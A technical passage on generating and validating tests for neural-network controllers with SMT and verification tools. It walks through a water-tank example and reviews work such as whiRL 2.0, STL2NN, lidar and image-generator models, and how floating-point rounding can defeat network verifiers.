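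| Steps | Simple, plain | Simple, built-in | Complex, plain | Complex, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.1 | 0.36 | 78.0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 660 | 0.40 | timeout | 0.98 |
| 5 | timeout | 0.47 | timeout | 3.80 |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.70 | timeout | 1.74 |
| 100 | out of memory | 5.94 | not reported | not reported |
| 500 | out of memory | 75.3 | not reported | not reported |

The plain encoding covers three steps, or 0.06 seconds of balancing. The built-in functions extend this to 500 steps, or ten seconds, because the solver then handles only five important values per step, four describing the cart and pole and one for the force. Precision also became a problem at that depth, because iSAT3 rounds every interval outwards to avoid losing a solution, and over hundreds of steps this widens the intervals. At 500 steps the team had to calculate with 1,024-bit numbers.

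The figure of 500 steps overstates how useful the method is for generating tests. The complex property is closer to a typical test objective, and its deepest reported query has ten steps. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that the method could handle only rather small depths and very basic safety properties.

### Keeping the work from earlier steps

One way to reuse the solver's results from depth 10 when raising the depth to 11 is to compute the exact set of states after each step and start the next step from that set. For the tank, the levels lie between 0 and 3 at first, then between 1 and 3.5, 2 and 4.5, and 3 and 6.5 after successive steps. The last range extends above 4.5, so a violation exists. To obtain the test, the tester picks a level above 4.5, such as 6.0, and works back through the stored ranges to find a starting level and three inflows that lead to it.

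Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, did this for plants with two state variables, where the sets are polygons. Their tool cuts the region of interest into pieces on which the network is linear, then moves the corners of each piece to their next positions, which gives the exact next set. There can be far fewer pieces than phase patterns. They found about 31,000 to 39,000 pieces in two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, and each slice took 10 to 13 seconds.

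The table compares the tool with Reluplex on three controllers, with an hour allowed for each. It shows how many steps each method completed. All three plants were linear.

| Controller | Exact sets | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Reluplex had to start again at each new depth. It also needs a separate query for each convex part of the unsafe region, which is not convex as a whole because it surrounds the safe states. The exact sets handle several separate regions directly.

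The pendulum example shows that a short search can miss a failure. The pendulum's angle and speed start within 0.35 of zero and must stay within 0.5. The exact method took about 30 minutes to find that the controller keeps them there for 50 steps and fails on the 51st. Reluplex, which covered two steps, found no failure. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the original network's tanh with a piecewise-linear version, so a tester would still need to run the failing start on the original controller.

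The method depends on having few state variables. With four, as in the cart and pole, the polygons become four-dimensional polytopes, and the number of corners can grow quickly. The Reluplex figures are also old, since Marabou has long replaced it.

### Induction for networks

As with the hand-written controller, a tester can use k-induction to prove something about runs of any length.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the learned controller always fills the tank to 3 at some point. The query asks for k levels in a row that are all below 3, starting from any level of 0 or more:

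x(0) ≥ 0, x(0) < 3, x(1) < 3, …, x(k − 1) < 3, with the controller and plant constraints between them.

For k = 3 a solution exists, with levels of 0, 1 and 2 and no inflow. For k = 4 the solver returns "unsat", so every run reaches 3 within three steps, whatever the inflow. A further query with a single copy of the network shows that no step leads from 3 or more to below 3. Together the two results prove that every run violates the tank's second requirement, that a level of 3 or more must fall below 3 within three steps. A failing test alone would not show that the fault affects every run.

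*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies such queries to controllers for computer networks. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, uses Marabou as the solver. It first looks for a violation of length k from a permitted start. If it finds none, it tries a k-induction proof, and if that also fails, it increases k by one and repeats both steps. The first version of whiRL only searched for violations.

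### Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. After each adjustment, it measures whether delays are growing, how the current delay compares with the lowest so far, and how much faster data leaves than arrives. Its neural network takes the last ten sets of these three measurements as its 30 inputs and has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. A positive output raises the sending rate, and a negative output lowers it.

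Consecutive inputs overlap because each step adds one set of measurements and drops the oldest. whiRL 2.0 encodes this overlap in the formula. Five copies of Aurora then have 42 separate inputs instead of 150, so the solver has much less to search.

Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties, which state that something eventually happens. The first is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent, and its proof took a few seconds at k = 2. The second is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if data keeps leaving at least twice as fast as it arrives while delays stay low. Its proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop. Five copies of the network have 240 ReLUs in total, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network.

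The first whiRL had already shown that Aurora can violate a related safety property by lowering its rate at once under excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues then looked for the worst case by using the solver to check whether the output could fall below a given value, and narrowed that value by repeated halving. The search took seconds and gave a limit on how sharply Aurora can slow down by mistake. A tester can use this method to judge quickly how serious a fault is before searching for more examples of it.

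These properties limit each measurement to a range but contain no equation for how the chosen rate affects the next measurement. The proofs therefore cover any traffic within those ranges. A violation may not be a useful test, because real traffic may never produce that sequence of measurements.

The team also trained several new Aurora networks on the same data until they earned about the same reward as the original. Some failed to slow down in poor conditions only when the highest past sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on the ratios' absolute values. A test that reveals this fault in one network may therefore miss it in another that earned about the same reward.

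Pensieve, which chooses the resolution for the next few seconds of a video, has 25 inputs. The original whiRL found that Pensieve can fail to raise the resolution when downloads are fast. whiRL 2.0 proved with k = 1 that the highest resolution is never the most likely choice when downloads are slow. The proof took about 20 minutes and assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

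DeepRM assigns jobs to a group of computers. It should wait when no processors or memory are free, but the first version of whiRL found counterexamples for queues of small jobs and for queues of large ones. Amir and colleagues found the common cause with a broader query that allowed any amount of free resources. It proved that if all five jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always scores starting the second job higher than waiting. The two counterexamples were therefore typical cases of one learned bias. The proof took a few seconds and needed only one evaluation of the network, so such a query is worth trying before unrolling several steps.

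### Turning the requirement into a network

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) represents the controller, the plant and the requirement as one neural network. The requirement's part of the network, STL2NN, calculates the robustness value of an STL formula. It needs no training because the formula determines all its weights.

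An STL robustness value consists of minima and maxima, and ReLUs can compute both exactly:

min(p, q) = ½ [ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(−p − q) − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(q − p)],
max(p, q) = ½ [ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(−p − q) + ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p)].

In both lines, the first two terms add up to p + q. The other two ReLUs give the distance between p and q, which the minimum subtracts and the maximum adds.

The failing run of the tank has levels of 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 6, so the values of 4.5 − x are 2.5, 1, 0 and −1.5. STL2NN takes the minimum of each successive pair, which gives 1 and −1.5, and then the minimum of those two, which is −1.5. The three comparisons need 12 ReLUs, twice as many as the three copies of the controller contain.

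The tournament keeps the network shallow because the depth grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. A minimum over 101 values, for example, needs seven rounds. The depth also grows in proportion to the size of the formula, and the total number of ReLUs still grows with the length of the run.

Hashemi and colleagues join STL2NN to a second network that computes the run. Each block of the second network passes on all earlier states and adds the next one, so the network widens with every step. The joined network takes the starting state as input and outputs the robustness value. A negative output means a violation, so the problem becomes a query about one evaluation of the joined network. For the tank, the inflows would also be inputs.

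The construction requires the plant to be linear or a ReLU network. The tank's plant is linear. For most of their nonlinear examples, Hashemi and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate the plant, using at least a million simulated steps. The result then applies to that network, which may behave differently from the original equations.

Their tool passes sets of values through the joined network and calculates the range of its output, without using an SMT solver. The exact version splits a set whenever a ReLU could be in either phase. The approximate version avoids these splits, but the range it calculates may be too wide.

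| System | Steps | Exact range | Time | Approximate range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Three-variable system | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |

All three systems meet their requirements. For the first two, the approximate range includes negative values, so it cannot rule out a violation. The exact calculation for these two takes more than 30 times as long. The approximate calculation is good enough for the cruise control, which stays well clear of a violation. It therefore makes sense to try the approximate calculation first and use the exact one only when the approximate range includes zero.

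The formula itself can make the problem much harder. In one set of experiments, an object had to visit a series of regions within given times. The plant and controller networks each had one hidden layer of eight units. Checking two regions took 78 seconds and checking three took 1,955, although the horizon grew only from 32 to 35 steps. Four regions took 2,369 seconds. When the team then moved the deadline for the last region by one step, the requirement failed, with robustness as low as −0.33.

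Dividing the starting states into smaller parts helps with larger controllers. For a linear plant with a controller of three 30-unit layers, the team checked 60 steps on 25 separate parts. Each part took between 6 seconds and 53 minutes, and the total was about 4.3 hours.

For networks with tanh and other smooth activation functions, the paper describes a sampling method. The tool calculates a limit on how fast the robustness value can change as the starting state moves, then tests the corners of a small box of starting states. If the lowest value at the corners is high enough relative to this limit and the size of the box, no starting state inside the box can fail. Otherwise, the tool divides the box and tries again. If a corner itself has a negative value, the tool returns it as a counterexample, which can be used directly as a test.

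The limit can become very large over a long run. Above a level of 3, the tank's network doubles any difference between two levels at every step, so the boxes must shrink accordingly. For a quadrotor model over 20 steps, most of the 64 boxes took about 40 minutes each. For general nonlinear differential equations, the calculated limits were too loose to be conclusive.

### Plants with several possible next states

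So far, the queries for failing tests each search for a single run. Computation tree logic (CTL) can also describe all the runs that branch from a state. A CTL formula has A ("on every path") or E ("on some path") before each temporal operator. A bounded version limits the number of steps.

Suppose the tank's inflow is either 0 or 0.5, so that every level has two possible successors. The safety requirement for three steps is

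AG≤3 (x ≤ 4.5).

Its negation is that some path reaches a level above 4.5. The solver needs to find only one such path, using three copies of the network, and the result is an ordinary test.

The formula EF≤3 (x ≥ 4) means that some sequence of inflows fills the tank to 4 within three steps. If this must hold from every start, a counterexample is a start from which all eight sequences fail. The solver then has to follow the whole tree, which takes seven copies of the network: one for the start, two for the levels after one step and four for those after two steps. An empty tank is a counterexample, because even the strongest inflow gives levels of only 1.5, 3 and 3.5. A tester can confirm this only by running all eight sequences or by showing that a weaker inflow never leads to a higher level.

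A mixed-integer program encodes "some successor" as a choice, with one 0-or-1 variable per successor. It encodes "every successor" by copying the remaining formula once per successor, so with b successors per step and k steps, the number of copies can grow like bᵏ.

A checker can also write a separate program for each path and run the programs on different processors. For the tank's safety requirement, paths of three steps give eight programs. Only the four in which the first inflow is 0.5 have solutions. The checker can stop as soon as one program returns a test, so this approach suits faults that appear after a few steps. The number of programs still grows exponentially with the depth.

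The approach requires a limited number of successors for each state and action, and a network and plant that are both piecewise linear. Under these conditions, checking a safety requirement over a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, as is the query for a single evaluation of the network. Checking formulas that mix A and E is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input size, though possibly in exponential time.

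Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every such question, even if each state has only one successor. A ReLU network in a loop with a simple plant can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether the loop ever reaches a given state is at least as hard as the halting problem. A procedure that keeps raising k may therefore never finish.

### Multi-step checking in 2026

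In their survey, Marzari and colleagues still describe multi-step checking as requiring far more computation than checking a single action. The plant, the temporal formula and the uncertainty over a long run all add to the computation. For requirements in LTL, one common approach turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which obligations remain, and combines it with a model of the plant and controller. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. Marzari and colleagues consider exact checking in this form intractable when the system has many variables or the runs are long.

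The times reported from 2015 to 2023, however, are a poor guide to what a tester could achieve with current software. whiRL 2.0 can use other network verifiers in place of Marabou, and several have become much faster since its experiments. Other verifiers, including bound-propagation tools for other activation functions, can also check the network that Hashemi and colleagues build. Faster tools would reduce the time per query, but the number of possible phase patterns would still multiply with every added step.

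Other recent work avoids long unrolled formulas with safety certificates that cover runs of any length, such as the barrier certificates described at the beginning. Marzari and colleagues point out that this moves the difficulty to the certificate, which is often a neural network that needs checking too. A failed check is also less useful as a test because it gives a single state and no run that leads there.

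## Why a test found by the solver may fail on the real system

The values that a solver returns satisfy the formula, but the formula is only a description of the controller, the plant and their surroundings. Where that description is wrong, the solver can return a spurious test, whose run violates the requirement in the model but not on the real system. The same errors can also hide a real failure, in which case the solver returns "unsat" and gives no test.

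### Starts and disturbances that never occur

The tank's formula allows any inflow between 0 and 0.5 at every step, and the failing test for the learned controller uses inflows of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If a slow valve limits the change in inflow to at most 0.1 per step, the drop from 0.5 to 0 is impossible and nobody can run the test.

The tester can describe the valve with an environment constraint, −0.1 ≤ w(i+1) − w(i) ≤ 0.1. The solver can then return inflows of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which give levels of 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.4. The fault is real, although the valve could not produce the inflows in the first test.

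Hand-written controllers have the same problem. When Buzhinsky and Vyatkin generate tests, the uncertain variables take their values arbitrarily and independently. If two such variables are a start button and a stop button, both may be pressed at every step of a test. To exclude such tests, an engineer has to write the restriction into the plant model.

The starting state can also be unrealistic. Amir and colleagues let the congestion controller Aurora start in any state, because it should recover from every situation. A proof that covers every starting state also holds for real runs, but a violation may start in a state that no real run reaches.

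A second query can often determine whether the system can reach the state where the test starts. Suppose the tester lets the tank with the learned controller start at any level up to 4.5, and the solver returns a single step from 4.4 to 5.8. The tester then checks whether a run from a permitted starting level, between 0 and 3, can reach 4.4. A run from 3 with inflows of 0.5 and 0.4 does, and joining it to the original step gives a complete three-step test. If the solver finds no such run at any depth that is practical to search, the violation remains unconfirmed.

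Testers sometimes risk spurious tests for speed. In whiRL 2.0, the user can drop inputs that seem irrelevant to a property. The reduced formula allows every run of the original system and some extra ones, so if the solver returns "unsat", the original system has no counterexample either. A counterexample may be one of the extra runs, and the tool then returns to the full query.

Constraints can also make the solver miss real violations, because each one excludes runs that might occur on the real system. For example, if the tester assumes that the inflow never exceeds 0.1, the solver finds no violation at depth 3. But if a storm delivers 0.4 in a single step, the tank can exceed its limit within three steps.

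The tester can search for the smallest inflow limit that still permits a failure instead of guessing one. Amir and colleagues narrow input ranges by repeated halving, and the same search works for the tank. If no inflow exceeds W, the highest level after three steps is 3 + 7W, so a violation requires W to be above about 0.214. An engineer who knows the site can probably say whether inflows that large occur.

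Constraints can also contradict each other or the plant's equations, which makes every query unsatisfiable even if the controller violates the requirement. The tester should therefore check that the solver can find at least one run that satisfies the constraints before searching for violations.

### Errors in the plant model

Suppose the real tank leaks 0.02 per step and the model leaves out the leak. The solver's test for the learned controller starts at 3, with an inflow of 0.4 at the first step and none afterwards.

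| Step | Predicted level | Real level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.38 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.74 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.46 | 0.14 |

The real tank stays below 4.5 and passes. When the level is above 3, the learned controller doubles any difference between the modeled and real levels at every step, and the leak adds another 0.02 each time, so the difference grows faster than it would from the leak alone.

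More generally, suppose the model is wrong by at most e per step, and the closed loop multiplies the difference between two states by at most L. After k steps, the prediction can be wrong by up to

e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

For the tank, with e = 0.02 and L = 2, this is 0.14 after three steps and more than 10 after nine.

With the hand-written controller, the error usually grows more slowly but can jump at the guard. The controller fills the tank when the level is 2.99 and drains it when the level is 3.01. With no inflow, the next levels are 3.99 and 2.01, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 1.98 in one step.

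Errors enter plant models in several ways. Buzhinsky and Vyatkin mention that engineers sometimes leave out parts of a system or round real values coarsely to make model checking feasible. They also note that software can build a plant model from recorded behavior. A plant that works well rarely runs close to its limits, so the recordings may contain little data on the states that a failing test visits. The ReLU networks that Hashemi and colleagues trained to imitate their plants can also be inaccurate where training data are sparse. Scheibler and colleagues translated the simulator used in training, so their formula also contains any errors in how that simulator models a real cart and pole.

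Running a test on the model again does not reveal errors in the model. In Buzhinsky and Vyatkin's framework, a model checker also runs the finished tests, using a model of the same plant. If that model leaves out a leak, the test still gives the predicted result.

One apparent remedy is to add an unknown error d(k), between −0.02 and 0.02, to the tank's equation:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k) + d(k).

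Allowing a bounded error in the model is useful for proofs, because "unsat" then covers every error within that bound. But it can produce tests that don't work on the real system, because the solver may choose whichever errors satisfy its constraints. For example, it could return a starting level of 3 with a single inflow of 0.35 and an error of +0.02 at every step, which gives a final level of 4.54. If the real tank matches the original model exactly, the same inflow produces only 4.4.

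The tester needs inputs that cause a violation whatever the prediction error is. Some solvers accept formulas with "for every", but these are usually much harder to solve, and adding a margin is simpler. Since the prediction can be wrong by at most 0.14 after three steps, the tester asks the solver for a predicted level above 4.64 instead of 4.5. A single inflow of 0.42 gives a predicted level of 4.68 and a real level of 4.54, so the leaking tank violates the requirement as intended.

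For a run of nine steps, the margin would have to exceed 10, which is useless for a tank with a limit of 4.5. Long tests need a more accurate model instead. Engineers can estimate a model's error by predicting one step ahead from each recorded state of the real plant and comparing the prediction with the next recorded state.

Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and reality as an open problem in verifying learned policies. Most methods assume that the plant's behavior is known or closely approximated, but real systems face disturbances and change over time. Researchers have not settled whether a guarantee should then apply to the policy alone, to the closed loop, or to a set of possible environments.

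### Lidar and camera inputs

The tank's controller reads the level directly, but many robots rely on cameras or on lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. For these robots, the formula must also include a sensor model, which relates the state of the plant to the network's inputs.

A solver can check a single decision without a model of the robot's environment. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual approach, which starts from one set of sensor distances and lets each distance vary slightly to represent noise. Because the distances vary independently, the solver may choose a combination that no arrangement of walls would produce. In a test over several steps, each new set of distances must also match the robot's new position.

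*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019) gives a geometric solution for lidar. The robot moves among obstacles with straight sides. If a beam has a fixed direction and keeps hitting the same wall, the distance it measures is a linear function of the robot's position.

For example, a robot at (x, y) points a beam right, towards a wall at x = 10. A box stands in between, with its left side at x = 6 for y between 2 and 4. When the robot is to the left of the box, the beam measures 6 − x if y is between 2 and 4, and 10 − x otherwise. Each further beam adds similar boundaries, and together the boundaries divide the floor into regions within which every reading is a linear expression in x and y.

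Sun and colleagues compute these regions in polynomial time. Within a region, the lidar, the network's ReLUs and the robot's linear motion can all be written as constraints that a solver can handle. The solver determines which regions the robot can reach from each region, and the resulting map shows the regions from which the robot is certain to avoid the obstacles. A preparatory step saves time by ruling out many impossible combinations of ReLU phases. They demonstrated the method in simulations with networks of increasing complexity.

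A test based on the map alone may be spurious. The robot may be able to move from region A to region B, and from part of B to an obstacle, but be unable to reach that part of B from A. To get a real test, a tester can take the sequence of regions from the map and solve the unrolled formula along it. The encoding also depends on an accurate floor plan and fixed beam directions. If the robot can turn, the formula includes sines and cosines.

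Camera images are harder to model, because light, texture and perspective affect every pixel. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a network to generate the images that a controller uses to steer a taxiing aircraft. The network takes the aircraft's state and values that represent other variation between images, and outputs a plausible view of the runway.

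When the generator's output feeds into the controller, the two form a single network with only a few inputs, which existing verification tools can handle. The team proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the center. VNN-COMP's benchmark with an image generator and checker has a similar structure.

The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so the team also measured how well the generator covers the range of plausible images. If its training images contain no fog, for example, the solver is unlikely to find a failure caused by fog. The generator may also produce images that no camera would take, and a counterexample can depend on one of them. To confirm a counterexample, a tester has to put the aircraft or a good simulator into the same state and record a new image.

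Hand-written controllers have this difficulty too. If one brakes whenever a detector reports a pedestrian, the test still needs a model of what the detector reports.

### Random choices and memory

Many learned policies assign a probability to each action and then choose one at random according to those probabilities. The solver can instead choose any action with a probability above zero. A satisfying assignment then means that the violation is possible, but not that it is likely.

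Suppose a violation requires four unlikely actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, so the whole run has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A tester would have to repeat it about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the violation once. If the first few attempts pass, the test looks spurious even though the fault is real.

The tester can make such a run repeatable by treating the random numbers the program draws as part of the test input. The solver chooses them along with the inflows, and the replay feeds them to the controller.

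Another option is to exclude unlikely actions. Policies usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to eʸ, where y is the action's score. The solver can compare two actions' probabilities without encoding the exponential, because their ratio depends only on the difference between the scores. An action is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one exactly when its score is within ln 10, or about 2.3, of the highest score. This condition is linear in the scores, so the solver can restrict every step to actions that the policy takes reasonably often.

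Some systems switch off the randomness after training and always take the highest-scoring action. The encoding of such a policy is exact if the deployed program also works this way. The proof about Pensieve, for example, concerns only the most likely resolution, so a version that chooses randomly could still sometimes pick the highest resolution during slow downloads. A satisfying assignment does not show how often a failure happens. For that, Marzari and colleagues describe probabilistic methods that sample runs or calculate bounds on the probability of a violation.

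A test may also fail because the controller has memory. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses in the next, so the same level can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

Suppose the tank's controller adds at most 1 per step and remembers a running average m of earlier levels, which is never negative:

m(k+1) = ½ m(k) + ½ x(k).

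If the solver can choose the memory freely, it may combine a level of 4.4 with a memory of 0. The real system cannot reach this combination. The level can rise by at most 1.5 per step, so a tank at 4.4 must have been at 2.9 or higher one step earlier, which means the memory is at least 1.45.

A trained network's memory may hold hundreds of numbers, and nobody knows what most of them stand for. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard methods cannot tell which hidden states a real history can produce, so they may return spurious counterexamples. Some researchers replace the network with a finite set of abstract states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory.

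A tester can avoid unreachable hidden states by starting every run from the value to which the program resets its memory, because each later hidden state then follows from a history that the formula contains. But the formula needs a copy of the network for every step since the reset, even if the interesting part of the run comes much later. The test must also include the whole history, because the tester cannot set the memory of a sealed device directly.

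Hand-written controllers also have memory, in timers, counters and latches. A solver that starts in the middle of a run can give these a combination of values that cannot occur in a real run. For these controllers, an engineer can usually write down the missing rule, such as "the timer is zero while the pump is off".

Transformers, which take a history of observations as input instead of updating a hidden state, add another obstacle. Their attention mechanism uses softmax inside the network, so the network is not piecewise linear. Marzari and colleagues consider both this nonlinearity and the varying length of the history unsolved problems for verification.

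### Rounding

At depth 2, the solver found no violation for the tank's learned controller, because the highest possible level is exactly 4.5. Suppose the trained weight was 2.001 and someone rounded it to 2 when writing the formula. At a level of 3.5, the real network adds 0.5005 instead of 0.5. With an inflow of 0.5, the tank then reaches 4.5005, a violation that the solver missed because of the rounding.

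Computers constantly make smaller errors of this kind. The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven decimal digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the first sum rounds back to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

A general SMT solver can calculate with exact fractions, but most network verifiers use floating point for speed. Because of rounding, their results may differ from both the exact values and the values the controller computes.

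Rounding can also affect a controller made of written rules. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1. If similar sums bring the tank's level to the guard's threshold of 3, the controller may fill the tank where exact arithmetic would drain it, and the next levels would then differ by 2.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding to refute a verifier. They worked with MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, and with small image classifiers. The verifier's task was to prove that no small change to an image alters its classification. The attack had three steps:

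1. Darken an image until the verifier only just declares it safe.
2. Find the permitted variation of this image for which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change groups of pixels at random by at most 0.0000002, and keep each change that reduces the lead, until the real network gives a wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions in the machine-learning library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method, accounted for 32 of these, and the other four methods for 8 to 18 each.

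These images were designed to be on the edge of failure, so the share of 82 in 320 does not apply to ordinary inputs. But a solver often returns tests on such an edge, because the simplex method works with the corners of the permitted region. Many of the tank's tests start at exactly 3 or use an inflow of exactly 0.5.

There is more reassuring evidence about the opposite error, in which a counterexample disappears in floating point. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from an earlier VNN-COMP into C and reran the competition's counterexamples. Of 208 properties with a reported violation, they dropped only two because they could not reproduce any counterexample. Neither property involved the control networks in the set, which perform tasks such as balancing a pole and docking a spacecraft. However,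 each counterexample covers a single evaluation of the network, so the result does not show how rounding errors build up in a control loop.

The hardware and software around a network can matter even more than its number format. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built image classifiers with a hidden unit that adds very large and very small numbers. The sum depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and it determines whether the network behaves normally or wrongly.

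On the same graphics processor with the same software, one of these networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. The team tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. None detected the networks that react to precision or the hardest of those that react to the order of additions, although that last network behaved normally in every environment the team tried.

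Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. Still, a controller usually processes one state at a time, while a tester may run thousands of tests in a batch, so the replay can add numbers in a different order from the deployed controller. Running important tests one at a time is an easy way to avoid this.

Jia and Rinard warn that a margin doesn't guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a verifier's error may be much larger than expected for some networks, and someone who controls the weights can enlarge it at will. This is a serious objection to relying on "unsat", but it matters less for a test because the tester can run it.

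They propose a stricter remedy, quantization, which restricts weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the accumulated rounding error stays below 0.005. Rounding each result to the nearest 0.01 then removes the error, so the verifier and the controller agree. The designers have to choose this restriction before deployment and may have to retrain the network. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier can instead follow the same order of operations as the controller if the computing environment is completely predictable.

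### Checking the controller's code

A tester can also give a verifier the controller's program instead of a formula about real numbers. Software verifiers such as CPAchecker can treat the program's numbers as bit-vectors, so they account for every rounding step.

For the tank, a short program would choose an arbitrary starting level and inflows within the permitted ranges, run the network and the tank's equation three times, and call an error function if the level exceeded 4.5. The verifier looks for inputs that reach that call. The error check is another form of never claim, and the resulting test is bit-exact.

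Such checks can find faults that do not appear in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), should never fall as x rises. In the C version that Manino and colleagues tested, the output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

Software verifiers still work poorly on whole networks. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested six leading verifiers on 607 properties of network code, with 900 seconds of computing time for each. All six returned many wrong verdicts relative to correct ones. About half of the cases without a verdict were timeouts on the larger networks.

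The 2025 study extended the benchmark to 912 programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The benchmark includes 296 properties of control networks. The researchers established the expected answers in advance, in some categories by trying every possible 32-bit input.

On average, the eight verifiers in this study gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, but a test over several steps requires several copies of a whole network.

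Part of the trouble is the standard C mathematics library. Functions such as the exponential and tanh can return different values in different implementations of the library, and the verifiers support them only partly. When the researchers supplied explicit code for these functions, the verifiers' results hardly improved.

Most of the tools improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after the first benchmark appeared. Checking the code of a hand-written controller is already realistic, since engineers routinely use software verifiers to find errors in large industrial programs. For a learned controller, it seems better to generate tests from the simpler formula and run them on the real code.

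### Replaying and repairing a test

A solver's test is only a candidate until someone has run it. The tester should first run it on the deployed program, with its own number format and hardware, connected to the most accurate simulator available. Where it is safe, the tester can then repeat the test on the plant itself, because even a good simulator may contain the same errors as the solver's formula.

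To find out what went wrong, the tester compares the solver's predicted trace with the replay step by step. The first clear difference usually points to the cause.

| First difference | Likely cause | What to change | Possible with written rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can produce the start or the disturbance | Missing environment constraint | Add the constraint, or find a run that leads to the start | Yes |
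| Sensor reading | Inaccurate sensor model | Correct the floor plan or improve the image generator | Yes, if the rules use such sensors |
| Action, for the same reading | Random choice, impossible memory or rounding | Fix the random numbers, start from the reset memory or require a margin | Yes, especially with timers and guards |
| Next state, for the same action | Inaccurate plant model | Correct the equation or require a margin | Yes |
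| Only the verdict | Wrong translation of the requirement, or a peak between steps | Correct the translation or add intermediate levels | Yes |

Tiny differences are normal, so the comparison needs a tolerance. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network computations, sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation by combining theoretical limits on rounding with errors measured in practice. Exact replay across different graphics processors is possible, but it slows the computation and takes a lot of engineering work.

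If the replay violates the requirement, the tester has confirmed the fault, even if the levels differ from the prediction. If it does not, the tester should let the run continue for a few steps before calling the test spurious. The leaking tank passed its three-step test with a level of 4.46, but without any further inflow the next level is 5.90. If the policy makes random choices and the tester cannot fix the random numbers, a single replay is weak evidence, and the tester should report how many of a large number of replays failed.

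After a spurious test, the tester corrects the formula or requires a larger margin, then solves again. If the cause remains unclear, the tester can exclude that test and look for another. The tester should exclude a small range around it, such as first inflows between 0.39 and 0.41, because otherwise the solver may return almost the same values. The excluded range may contain a real failure, so the tester should record the range and return to it when a better model is available.

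An "unsat" answer gives the tester no test to run on the real system, but the tester can still search for near misses by lowering the threshold in the query. With the weight rounded to 2, the tank's query for a level above 4.5 at depth 2 has no solution. A query for a level of at least 4.45 has one, and the solver can return a starting level of 3 with an inflow of 0.5 on both steps, which gives a predicted level of 4.5. On the real network, whose weight is 2.001, the same test produces a level of 4.5005, a violation that the original query missed.

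## Replacing the network with a model the solver can handle

When the network makes the unrolled formula too large, a tester can generate tests from a simpler model, called a surrogate. The surrogate may replace the network, the plant or the whole closed loop. It makes the transition relation small again but introduces a new source of error, so the tester still has to replay every test on the real system.

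### Distilling the network into a tree

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Decision trees suit a solver well because each path is a list of guards, such as "level below 2", and ends in a leaf that gives the action.

Suppose someone distils the tank's learned controller from runs without any inflow. On these runs the level climbs to 3 and stays there, and a tree with two leaves copies the network perfectly:

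u = 1 if x < 2, and u = 3 − x otherwise.

With this tree as the controller, a solver can prove that the level never exceeds 3.5, whatever the inflow. The network, however, violates the requirement after a single inflow of 0.4. At levels above 3, where the tree had no data, the tree drains the tank but the network adds water.

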